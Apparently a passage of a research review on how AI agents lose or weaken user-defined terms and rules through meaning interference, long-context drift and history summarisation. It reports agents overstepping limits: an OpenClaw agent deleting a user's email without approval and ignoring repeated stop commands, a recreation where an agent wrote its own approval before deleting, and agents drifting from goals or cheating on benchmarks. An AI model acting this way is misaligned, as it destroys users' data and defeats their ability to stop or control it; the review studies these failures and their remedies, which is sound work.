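The experiment doesn't explain why the old meaning interferes. It used opposites, the one group in which stronger associations didn't predict more interference. The borrowed activations also usually came from items with a different target, such as "cold" instead of "big", so they may have failed because they carried the wrong word. In that case, we would learn little from the failure about how the model connects "small" to "big".

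### How a model attaches a new meaning

Researchers call this connection binding. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, can bind very well when no existing meaning competes. For *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on arithmetic with symbols whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next, and the models reached nearly perfect accuracy. These models had trained for exactly this task, but their success suggests that the trouble with "doctor" comes from the meaning it already has.

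Two other studies support this. *ICLR* (2025) used examples in the prompt to place words in a new arrangement, and the model's activations reorganised to match. When the words were already related, such as the days of the week, the new arrangement still appeared but did not dominate the one from training. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), models that take both images and text used a made-up name least often for objects that already had a familiar name.

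But a model can also learn a new meaning and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models long sequences of words that traced paths through a hidden grid. The models' activations came to reflect the grid, yet the models struggled with simple puzzles that depended on it, solving about 40% on the smaller grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models solved more than 75%. This suggests it is better to tell an agent what "safe to delete" means than to let it infer the meaning from past deletions.

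With several definitions, the model also has to find the right one. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied this with lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" in nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Asked who loves pie, a model can use the position of the pair in the list, the words in the pair, or a direct pointer to the answer. Position worked well at the start and end of a list of 20 pairs. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of the model they examined most closely, which relied more on the other two methods. A model might have similar trouble with the middle entries of a long glossary, although the names and foods in the study, unlike redefined words, had no old associations to compete with the new ones.

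### Earlier readings stay in the context

Interference can come from the prompt as well as from training. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) gave models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday" followed by a correction to Monday. In eight of nine models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the old day still gained between 0.6 and 2.3 nats compared with a control in which Thursday was the day of a dinner. The models couldn't have learned the day of this meeting in training, so the pull came from the prompt.

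The design of these models helps explain this. A model computes the activations for a word from that word and the text before it, and doesn't revise them when later text changes how the word should be read. Ding showed the consequences with sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which readers first take to mean that the man hunted the deer. The mistaken reading affected how models continued later sentences. In the two largest models Ding patched, replacing the activations at "the deer" removed almost all of this effect.

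The same thing should happen in a definition. When a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", the model processes "doctor" before it reaches "forest", so the activations for that first "doctor" can reflect only the word's ordinary meaning. Nobody has tested whether this causes the interference in Wang's experiment, but it is one plausible source. Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than removing the old text, which supports the translation study's advice to leave unwanted definitions out of the prompt.

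Some evidence suggests that an old meaning can fade almost completely. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) put the word "toaster" into reports of medical trials as though it were a treatment. After about six mentions, a probe of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations consistently classified it as one. However, this was a case study of one word, and the probe only distinguished medical treatments from other things, so the model may still have linked toasters with bread.

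### Stored facts against supplied ones

There is more research on what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they know, for example by stating that the capital of Poland is London. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), earlier work suggests that models recall stored facts from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, but copy from the prompt using attention, which lets one token draw on others.

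Some researchers identified "memory heads" and "context heads", small attention units that seemed to promote either what the model had learned in training or what the prompt said. But Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that heads can change roles. They took the four strongest context heads in Gemma-2B for prompts with a single false sentence. When a whole paragraph supported the false claim, two of the four promoted memory instead. Engineers therefore may not be able to rely on turning down a fixed set of memory heads whenever a user supplies a definition. Turning off several helpful heads together also had mixed results, with three working better than ten.

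Strong memories tend to be harder to override, much as strong associations were for Wang. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), the odds that a model followed the prompt fell by 31% to 40% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity. But in *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found the expected link between a country name's frequency in text and reliance on memory in only 17 of 31 models, and it disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Rephrasing the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by at least 80 percentage points.

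The two kinds of study give different results on model size. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tend to stick to memory more, whereas Wang found somewhat less interference in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. One likely reason is that larger models have learned more facts that can conflict with a false claim. There is also good reason to reject the claim about Poland but no such reason to reject a definition, so results about false facts may not carry over to definitions.

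### When a small pull changes a decision

The same amount of interference can be harmless or serious, depending on how clear the decision was without it. Suppose an agent chooses between keeping and deleting a file in proportion to their probabilities, and "keep" is correct. If the ordinary meaning reduces the lead of "keep" by 2.5 nats, about the average for technical senses in Wang's study, the agent will still almost always keep the file if the lead was large, but may often delete it if the lead was small.

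| Lead of "keep" without interference | Chance of deletion without interference | Chance of deletion with interference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 nats | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| 3 nats | 5% | 38% |

A file that somebody opened yesterday might be like the first row, and a messy draft with an unclear backup record might be like the second.

Nobody has measured these leads in a working agent. Wang's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and they answered short prompts without first reasoning through the definition. The ordinary meaning may have little effect on an agent that writes out the three conditions and checks each one, as GPT-5.5's nearly perfect results with reasoning in the last section suggest.

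An agent that gets the first file right may still get later ones wrong, though. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models work out an object's state when a question requires it and don't keep a running record. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found something similar in three models of about 3 billion parameters. When a flower was red in reality and purple in a painting, the models kept both colours available and selected one when a query needed it. If definitions work the same way, an agent has to select the user's meaning of "safe to delete" again for each of the 400 files.

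## Does a definition weaken while its text is still in the context?

A definition can weaken even while its text is still in the context, either because later text uses the word differently or because the conversation gets very long. The evidence is much stronger for contrary text than for length. Several recent models follow their instructions through long tasks, but start to follow them less reliably when the context fills up with examples of an agent ignoring those instructions. Only the first experiment described here tests definitions, while the others test standing instructions, such as a goal, a persona or a formatting rule.

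### One contrary sentence

As the last section described, when Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B to read "letter" as "mouse", it tended to complete the sentence about the cat with "letter". Their main experiment put an extra sentence, which nothing in the prompt linked to the definition, between the definition and the sentence to complete. They drew the word pairs from only 30 common words, used ten extra sentences for each word, and compared the results with those from the same prompts without an extra sentence.

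The extra sentence either was ordinary ("The mouse eats crumbs") or swapped in the other word of the pair ("The letter eats crumbs"). The definition could also run in either direction, which gives four conditions.

| Condition | Definition | Extra sentence | Effect on the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Compatible | Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened it |
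| Competing | Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed it |
| Contradicting | Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed it |

In the reinforcing condition, the extra sentence uses "letter" for the animal, as the definition suggests. In the contradicting condition, the same sentence implies the opposite swap, and the model's probabilities came to resemble those it gave under the opposite definition. The competing sentence uses the animal's usual name, and the model went back to calling the animal "mouse". The compatible sentence shows only that "mouse" can still mean the animal, which leaves open what to call a letter. The model became less likely to write "mouse" for a letter, but it didn't switch back to "letter".

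The sentences had little effect without a definition. On its own, "The letter eats crumbs" raised the probability of "mouse" in the cat sentence by five percentage points and barely changed that of "letter". With a definition, the effect persisted across other wordings. One included the instruction to apply the definition "for the rest of this conversation", which is close to what users want from an agent. On the 56 pairs tested with this wording, a competing sentence raised the probability of the ordinary word by 34 points and lowered that of the stipulated word by 28.

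The competing result doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the definition, because the definition covered how to read a word and the test measured which word the model wrote. A model can read "letter" as "mouse" and still write "mouse" for the animal while following the definition. The contradicting result is more worrying because the model adopted a swap that nobody had asked for. However, the test used one mid-sized model answering without reasoning, and Goworek and Dubossarsky can't say whether it reinterpreted the words or just became more likely to repeat words it had recently seen.

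### Ordinary uses in tool output

Nobody has run this experiment on a working agent, so applying its result to agents is an inference. Agents read a lot of text by people who never saw the user's definitions. For example, an agent checking who owns a file might open a ticket tracker where hundreds of tickets are marked "Done" simply because somebody closed them.

Those tickets use the defined word in its ordinary sense, like the compatible sentences, so the experiment suggests that each would weaken the definition rather than reverse it. But the experiment used one sentence at a time, and an agent may read hundreds of tickets. Many of the tickets would probably also count as done under a strict definition, and those provide no contrary evidence. The agent can also see that the tickets came from a tool and not from the user, whereas Qwen2.5-14B was given no such information about the extra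 sentence.

### Contrary examples in the model's own replies

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested the effect of adding more contrary examples. In each conversation, the user asked for a certain kind of answer to every question, such as the reply "USA" or a translation into Russian. The researchers inserted up to 50 replies in which the model appeared to have done something else, such as answering "EU" or translating into French, and then checked how it answered the next question.

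When the answer was a fixed phrase, most of the 13 models followed the instruction half the time or less after just three contrary replies. Averaged over all conversation lengths, the rates ranged from 1% for Qwen3-235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 49%. Scores on general benchmarks didn't predict which models would keep following the instruction, and Camassa and Shiller don't know why the Llama models did so well.

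Models were more resistant when the task called for varied text, such as translations or computer code, following the instruction 43% of the time on average, compared with 27% for fixed phrases. To find out why, the researchers tested three models on two more tasks. When the models had to label each question "science" or "humanities", which takes some thought about the question, they were about as resistant as they were with fixed phrases. When they had to write a few sentences of facts about a set topic, whatever the question was, they were at least as resistant as on the other varied tasks. Variety in the output therefore seems to protect an instruction more than thinking about the input does, so an agent whose log consists of 400 verdicts of "keep" or "delete" would have little protection.

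Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's rate on the varied tasks from 57% to 92%, and that of Hermes-4 70B, an open model, from 4% to 60%. However, Hermes sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one. The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when the phrase was true or in line with its training ("I love being helpful") and 6% of the time when it was the opposite. A model may likewise stop following an odd definition sooner than a sensible one, though nobody has tested this.

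The test is a little unfair to the models. Its imaginary user sees up to 50 wrong answers without complaining, and a person in the model's place might well conclude that the user no longer cares about the instruction. But in the file store the user is probably away, so the agent shouldn't infer anything from the lack of complaints.

### Trading agents

An agent's history gets longer as it fills up with examples, so a long task can't show by itself whether the length or the examples weaken a definition. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio with the goal of minimising carbon emissions. In the main version, an agent first had to maximise profit for a number of simulated quarters as a step towards that goal, and then switch back to minimising emissions.

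All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini had drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always returned to the original goal, even after 64 quarters and about 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, it never bought the wrong shares once the profit phase had ended. Its one notable failure was not selling the wrong shares it already held after the longest profit phase, when the fund's stakeholders were also sending messages urging it to pursue profit.

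The researchers then replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents drifted much less in nearly every comparison, and the amount of filler made little difference. In another version, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift then increased with the number of replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to drift most again. When the researchers emptied the context but kept the portfolio, the trend disappeared, so the portfolio's growing complexity did not explain it either.

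Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly because they copy the behaviour in their context, and that distance from the instruction matters little. They call the evidence for copying suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The filler, one token repeated thousands of times, was also unusually easy to ignore, and real tool output of the same length might distract a model more.

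*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time the goal was profit, and messages pushed the agents towards cutting emissions. The newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

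In a harder version with a long change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models could identify the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but they kept the wrong shares they had inherited. Similarly, a strong model that takes over the file store from a weaker one might apply "safe to delete" correctly to new files but never recheck the earlier verdicts. Models don't always inherit errors this way. In a second simulation, about hospital triage, Menon and colleagues found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

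They also changed the agent's goal halfway through by rewriting its system prompt (the standing text at the top of the context). Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, while Claude with reasoning usually switched. Nobody told the agents about the change, so this is harder than noticing a message that says 90 days is now enough. But the result shows that an agent's past behaviour can also keep it from following a new instruction, so an agent that ignores a revised definition may be copying the earlier actions in its log.

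### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that rules fade over a conversation. Twelve models worked through a scripted software fault. In the second turn, they were given a policy with eight formatting rules, made up of three requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules. No message in any of the 4,416 trials encouraged the model to break a rule.

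The clearest decline was in Mistral Large 3. The table shows the percentage of its reports that complied with each rule, from 30 trials at each length.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
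| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never write "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist is too broad for these results, though a model could, as Gamage warns, keep producing its audit tag long after it has stopped obeying a security rule. Most of Mistral's decline comes from two formatting habits that are very common in technical reports, while its compliance with the ban on "however" held up. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but at turn 25 it also left out the required audit tag two-thirds of the time. Averaged over the rules, Qwen complied with 78% of the requirements and 79% of the prohibitions. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. Gamage has rule-by-rule results over time for just these three models and NVIDIA's Nemotron, whose results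 were erratic.

#### Two explanations

Gamage attributes the failures to the policy receiving less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. A prohibition is affected more because the model has to suppress a habit every time it writes. The results support this explanation, since the number of tokens in the context predicted failure and the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction.

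But another part of the study suggests that length isn't the main problem. In some trials, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens, and models generally broke more rules. Gamage also gave two models neutral tool descriptions that were slightly longer. Length accounted for 38% of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the descriptions seems to have mattered more. Neither model was among the four with rule-by-rule results, though, so this doesn't settle what happened to Mistral.

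The rival explanation is that the models imitate their own replies. A reply that begins with "STATUS:" gives the model an example to copy, but the absence of bullet points is less noticeable. Once a bullet point slips in, it becomes an example too. Gamage thinks imitation may help requirements survive but favours fading attention as the main cause of the decline, partly because models followed some requirements unreliably even when they had examples to copy. To separate the explanations, someone would need to test a model that reaches turn 25 with no violations in its history. Until then, imitation seems at least as likely as fading attention, because it also fits the results with contrary replies and trading agents.

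Long tasks can also go wrong for other reasons. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the wording of 15 office-style tasks the same and increased the data the agent had to handle from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 72% to 21%. Zeng and colleagues mention forgotten instructions as one cause, but the agents also reasoned less well, stopped exploring too early and got facts wrong. More data also means more work. These scores are a reason to expect errors in a store of 400 files, but they don't show that the definition of "safe to delete" would be the cause.

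### Stating an instruction again

If an instruction weakens, repeating it should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day over 28 turns, with the persona's description in the system prompt throughout. Four judge models rated short stretches of the conversation on an 18-item symptom scale, and a change in the ratings over time counted as drift.

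Repeating the full description at intervals reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%. Waiting until drift appeared before stepping in worked no better than a fixed schedule. The most effective method, in which another model wrote a short instruction about the behaviours that had slipped, reduced drift by 87%. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because that model could see the ratings on the same 18 items that the researchers used to measure success. None of the methods eliminated drift.

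As an alternative to repeating the text, *DIAL* (2026) adjusts the model's activations at every token to keep a chosen concept, such as superhero stories, in the response. The paper reports that this works better than prompting in conversations of several turns, and attributes the advantage to the fact that instructions given once tend to lose their effect as the conversation grows. The placement of repeated text may also matter. In the translation study, copies of a definition worked better when placed apart than side by side.

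### Drift that levels off

Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, followed three small and mid-sized open models through conversations of 8 to 10 turns. In one task, the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user increasingly asked for a more conversational style. In others, it played a customer with a fixed goal. At each turn $t$, the researchers calculated how far the model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for a model that keeps to the goal. They then related this difference, $D_t$, to its change by the next turn:

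$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, large differences tend to shrink, and the difference settles around $-a/b$. The models' differences settled this way, and reminders lowered the level at which they settled, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

A negative $b$ is weak evidence of a force that pulls a model back to its goal, because random variation can also make $b$ negative. An unusually bad turn is likely to be followed by a more typical one even if nothing is correcting the model. The stronger evidence is that the difference didn't keep growing, though ten turns is very short compared with the hundreds of steps an agent takes. Levelling off also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent that wrongly deletes one recently opened draft in every batch has a stable error rate.

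Even so, Dongre and colleagues give a good reason not to assume that every extra turn weakens a definition. The compaction experiments in the next section also support this, since agents with their full history in context generally kept following their rules.

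## What happens to a definition when the agent's history is summarised?

Summarising an agent's history can remove a definition from the context. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but several studies have measured the loss of standing instructions and found it to be large. Some models' summaries kept fewer than one rule in ten. Agents that had lost a rule often broke it, though far from always. A lost definition may be harder to spot than a lost rule, because the defined word tends to stay in the summary without its definition.

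### From history to summary

Most agent systems compact automatically once the history fills a set share of the context window. If $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history in tokens, $L$ the size of the window and $\alpha$ the chosen share, compaction starts when

$$\ell(H) \geq \alpha L$$

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share at 90% to 95%. Some systems compact much earlier to save money or keep the model focused.

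The system then adds a summarising prompt to the end of the history, and a model, usually the agent's own, writes the summary. Afterwards the agent has only that summary, the system prompt and anything it can look up again with its tools.

These summaries are very short. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' summaries of 100,000-token histories averaged about 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of history. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were nearly the same length, so a summary of the longer history has about the same space for a definition and ten times as much material to cover.

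The summarising prompt also affects what the summary keeps. The table covers four prompts, including the one from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the Codex prompt in full. Pi is the prompt that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses.

| Prompt | What the summary should contain |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's default | The current state, next steps and lessons learned |
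| Pi | The goal, constraints and preferences, progress, decisions, next steps and critical context |
| Codex | Progress and decisions, constraints and preferences, remaining steps and critical data |
| OpenCode, as Salle and colleagues used it | Work done and under way, files, next steps, constraints that should persist and technical decisions |

None of the four mentions definitions. A model could put the definition of "safe to delete" under constraints or critical context, but only if it predicted that the definition would matter later.

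Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slipstream* that every summary is a prediction about what the agent will need. In their tests on coding and web research, about 90% of compaction failures were omissions. The rest included distortions. In one case, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The instruction in the summary was to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code by following it.

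Most of these errors affected the agent's behaviour within three steps. Losing the definition of "safe to delete" would probably do so too, because the agent needs it for the next file. But losing the definition of "done" might have no effect for hundreds of steps, until the agent had to decide whether to stop.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent then lost her instruction.

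Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. She told it three times in three minutes to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was on.

The compaction explanation comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. It is plausible, but the screenshot shows only the chat, so we can't confirm from it that the summary omitted the instruction. A lost instruction wouldn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. The case also involves a standing instruction rather than a definition.

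### Recreating the incident

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's account. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and a tool for deleting them. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. The system compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using the Pi prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which approved a deletion.

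In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool.

The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of the 30 sessions where the agent deleted something. It was also missing in 47 sessions where the agent deleted nothing, so losing the rule did not always lead to a violation. The 30% deletion rate is less precise than it would be with 100 independent sessions, because the researchers continued each of only 20 summaries five times.

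#### Fifteen rules in long histories

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as not sending emails on the user's behalf and using metric units. They inserted each rule into long histories from ordinary chats, tool-using agents and web research. Another model then judged whether the rule was still in the compacted text.

On average, 17% of the rules survived, but this average covers very different methods. Two don't write summaries (one just keeps the last five turns), and they kept almost none of the rules. The open models that did write summaries kept about 9%. GPT-5.4-mini, which had histories of 220,000 tokens instead of 100,000, kept about 50%, but its results ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the prompt and the type of history.

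The researchers also checked whether gpt-oss-120b followed six of the rules when it could write its own replies and call tools.

| What the model could see | Replies that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full history, including the rule | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history that included the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule restated after it | 99.7% |

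After compaction, the model behaved almost as if nobody had given it the rule. The second row qualifies the last section's finding that agents generally follow rules in a full history, since about a quarter of these replies broke a rule that was still there. This is possibly because Wang and colleagues joined several separate agent sessions to make each history long enough, and a model could reasonably think that a rule from the first session applied only to that session.

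A rule's position strongly affected whether it survived summarisation. With the Pi prompt and histories from tool-using agents, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Users normally give their definitions at the start, where retention was lowest. Calling a rule important raised retention from 24% to 38% in the same histories, but most rules were still left out of the summary.

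#### Keeping a separate list

Wang and colleagues keep standing rules in a separate list instead of relying on the summariser to preserve them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing rule to the list. After compaction, the system attaches the list to the end of the summary. The lists kept 90% to 95% of the rules, and compliance on multiple-choice questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Telling the model in the summarising prompt to keep every constraint worked much less well. In ordinary chats, it raised retention to only 25% for one model and 38% for another.

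This extractor might still miss definitions. Its prompt restricts the small model to listing instructions that would still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and excludes instructions for the current task and background facts that don't imply a rule. "For this job, 'approved' means that I have typed APPROVE and the batch number" could be excluded on all three grounds. None of the 15 test rules defines a word, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well the extractor catches definitions.

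The list might also keep definitions that the user has since revised. Wang and colleagues describe how the extractor adds entries and avoids duplicates, but not how it removes old ones. If the user changed 180 days to 90, the list might contain both numbers.

### Company rules and safety norms

Losing a rule matters less if the model would follow it anyway. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each of nine tasks gave the agent a rule, then routine work, then a request that would break the rule. For example, the agent might be told not to email anyone outside the company and later be asked to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule.

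With the full history in context, no agent broke a rule. After a single compaction, agents broke one in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never seen the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen also had three other models judge whether the summary had kept the rule in 81 of the compacted runs. By majority vote, it had in 18, and the agent broke the rule in none of them. The agent broke the rule in 40% of the 63 runs where the summary had dropped it.

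Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Training often stops models from breaking the safety norms, whereas a company's spending limit is available to them only from the context.

A stipulated definition is like the spending limit in this respect, and losing it may be worse. A model that has lost the limit has no default amount to use instead, but one that has lost the definition of "safe to delete" can fall back on the phrase's ordinary meaning.

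Chen's main results come from very short summaries. When the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A higher limit would therefore have prevented many of the failures. But the history of a long job may be summarised several times, and in another of Chen's tests violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

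#### Who writes the summary

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke an organisation's rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record evidently came from its own summaries, since it broke the rule in over half its runs when it worked from another model's. The summariser mattered more than the agent, but the agent also made a difference, because Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Chen therefore goes a bit too far in concluding that the summariser causes the failure and not the agent. Anyone who uses a cheaper model to write the summaries should test that model separately.

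#### Where the rule is stored

The effect also depended on how the rule reached the agent. For three models and the five organisation-specific rules, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 points when it was in the agent's memory and 33 points when it came from a tool. It had no effect when the rule was in the system prompt, because the system didn't compact that text. Typing definitions into the chat is therefore the least safe of these options.

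Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, gives other rules the same protection by copying each one into a protected store and putting it back, word for word, after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. The three models that Chen tested on permitted requests completed 99% of them, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

Pinning works only for a rule that somebody can quote. The three definitions in the file store meet that condition. But if the user says at file 150 that a virus scan doesn't count as opening a file, that answer becomes part of what "safe to delete" means for the job. Pinning only the original wording would preserve the 180 days but lose the answer about virus scans, which is buried in the middle of the conversation.

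### When the score stays the same

Salle and colleagues found that losing instructions often has no visible effect on an agent's results. They tested four recent models on three benchmarks, each of which takes an agent hours. In one, ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild a program from only its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The user's first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation.

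On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two were missing by the tenth, even though the OpenCode prompt asks for constraints that should persist. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that drops out stays missing unless somebody states it again.

GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The GPT models also compacted their histories far more often than Claude, so they probably produced most of the later summaries, which would explain part of the apparent decline over time.

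Salle and colleagues tested whether compaction hurt the agents' work by starting it at different points, between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest. Its scores barely changed, and the same was true of Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex has a smaller window, and its score on PaperBench, a benchmark about reproducing research, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting.

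Scores can stay level because these benchmarks give the agent one fixed goal and let it save its work in files. An agent that forgets what it has built can check the files. It can't recover the ban on internet access that way, because the ban was only in the context. The score doesn't reveal the loss either, since it depends on whether the finished program works, not on how the agent built it.

In the file store example, the agent's score could be even more misleading. If somebody judged the agent by how many files it cleared, losing the definition of "safe to delete" would raise its score, because it would remove 120 files instead of 70.

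Missing rules don't always lead to bad behaviour, though. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) ran 90 trials with five models, some with a policy missing from the context or damaged, and no model proposed an unsafe action. Some of Salle and colleagues' agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they began.

Summaries of real work also keep more than the experiments might suggest. Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction in 44 sessions with coding agents. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They had no category for definitions, but "safe to delete" seems closest to an instruction about what to leave alone, the category with the highest loss rate.

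### The word without its meaning

The user of the file store explains once what "approved" means, but the word comes up again with every batch. A summary of the work will almost certainly contain it. After the third batch, the summary might read:

> Delete files only in approved batches. Batches 1 to 3 have been approved and deleted. The next step is to get batch 4 approved and delete the files that are safe to delete.

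All of this could be true, and the standing instruction is intact. But if the user now writes "looks good so far", the agent has no information in its context that this doesn't count as approval. It would have to notice that a definition was missing, which the next section discusses.

A test of rule retention would probably miss the problem as well. The judge in Wang and colleagues' study decided whether a reader could recover the rule from the summary. A summary that kept "Delete only in approved batches" would pass, although the agent would no longer know which batches count as approved.

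A summary can also keep a definition but weaken it. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, argue that summaries lose exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first. The user's definition of "safe to delete" consists almost entirely of such details, so a summary might reduce it to "old files with backups", omitting the 180 days and the owner's release. In a similar example from Santos-Grueiro, a rule to delete files only after a particular check succeeds becomes "cleanup artifacts when appropriate".

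No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent keeps using a defined term but stops following the definition after its history is summarised. The closest evidence comes from three studies of related problems.

*Relevant but Incomplete* (2026) studied software that shortens a text by deleting parts of it. In long documents from seven subject areas, 25% to 37% of the remaining sentences referred to something the software had deleted. A summary that keeps the word "approved" but drops its definition has the same problem. However, a model that writes a fresh summary can fill such gaps, so its rate could be much lower.

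*MemShift* (2026) tests definitions, but in an agent's long-term memory. In one example, the user redefines "active project" to mean one with a task created or updated in the last 14 days. The memory may still hold a list of active projects made under the old definition. A summarised history could have the same problem. If the summary lists 70 files as safe to delete and the user then changes the cutoff from 180 days to 90, the list is out of date even though the agent has the new definition.

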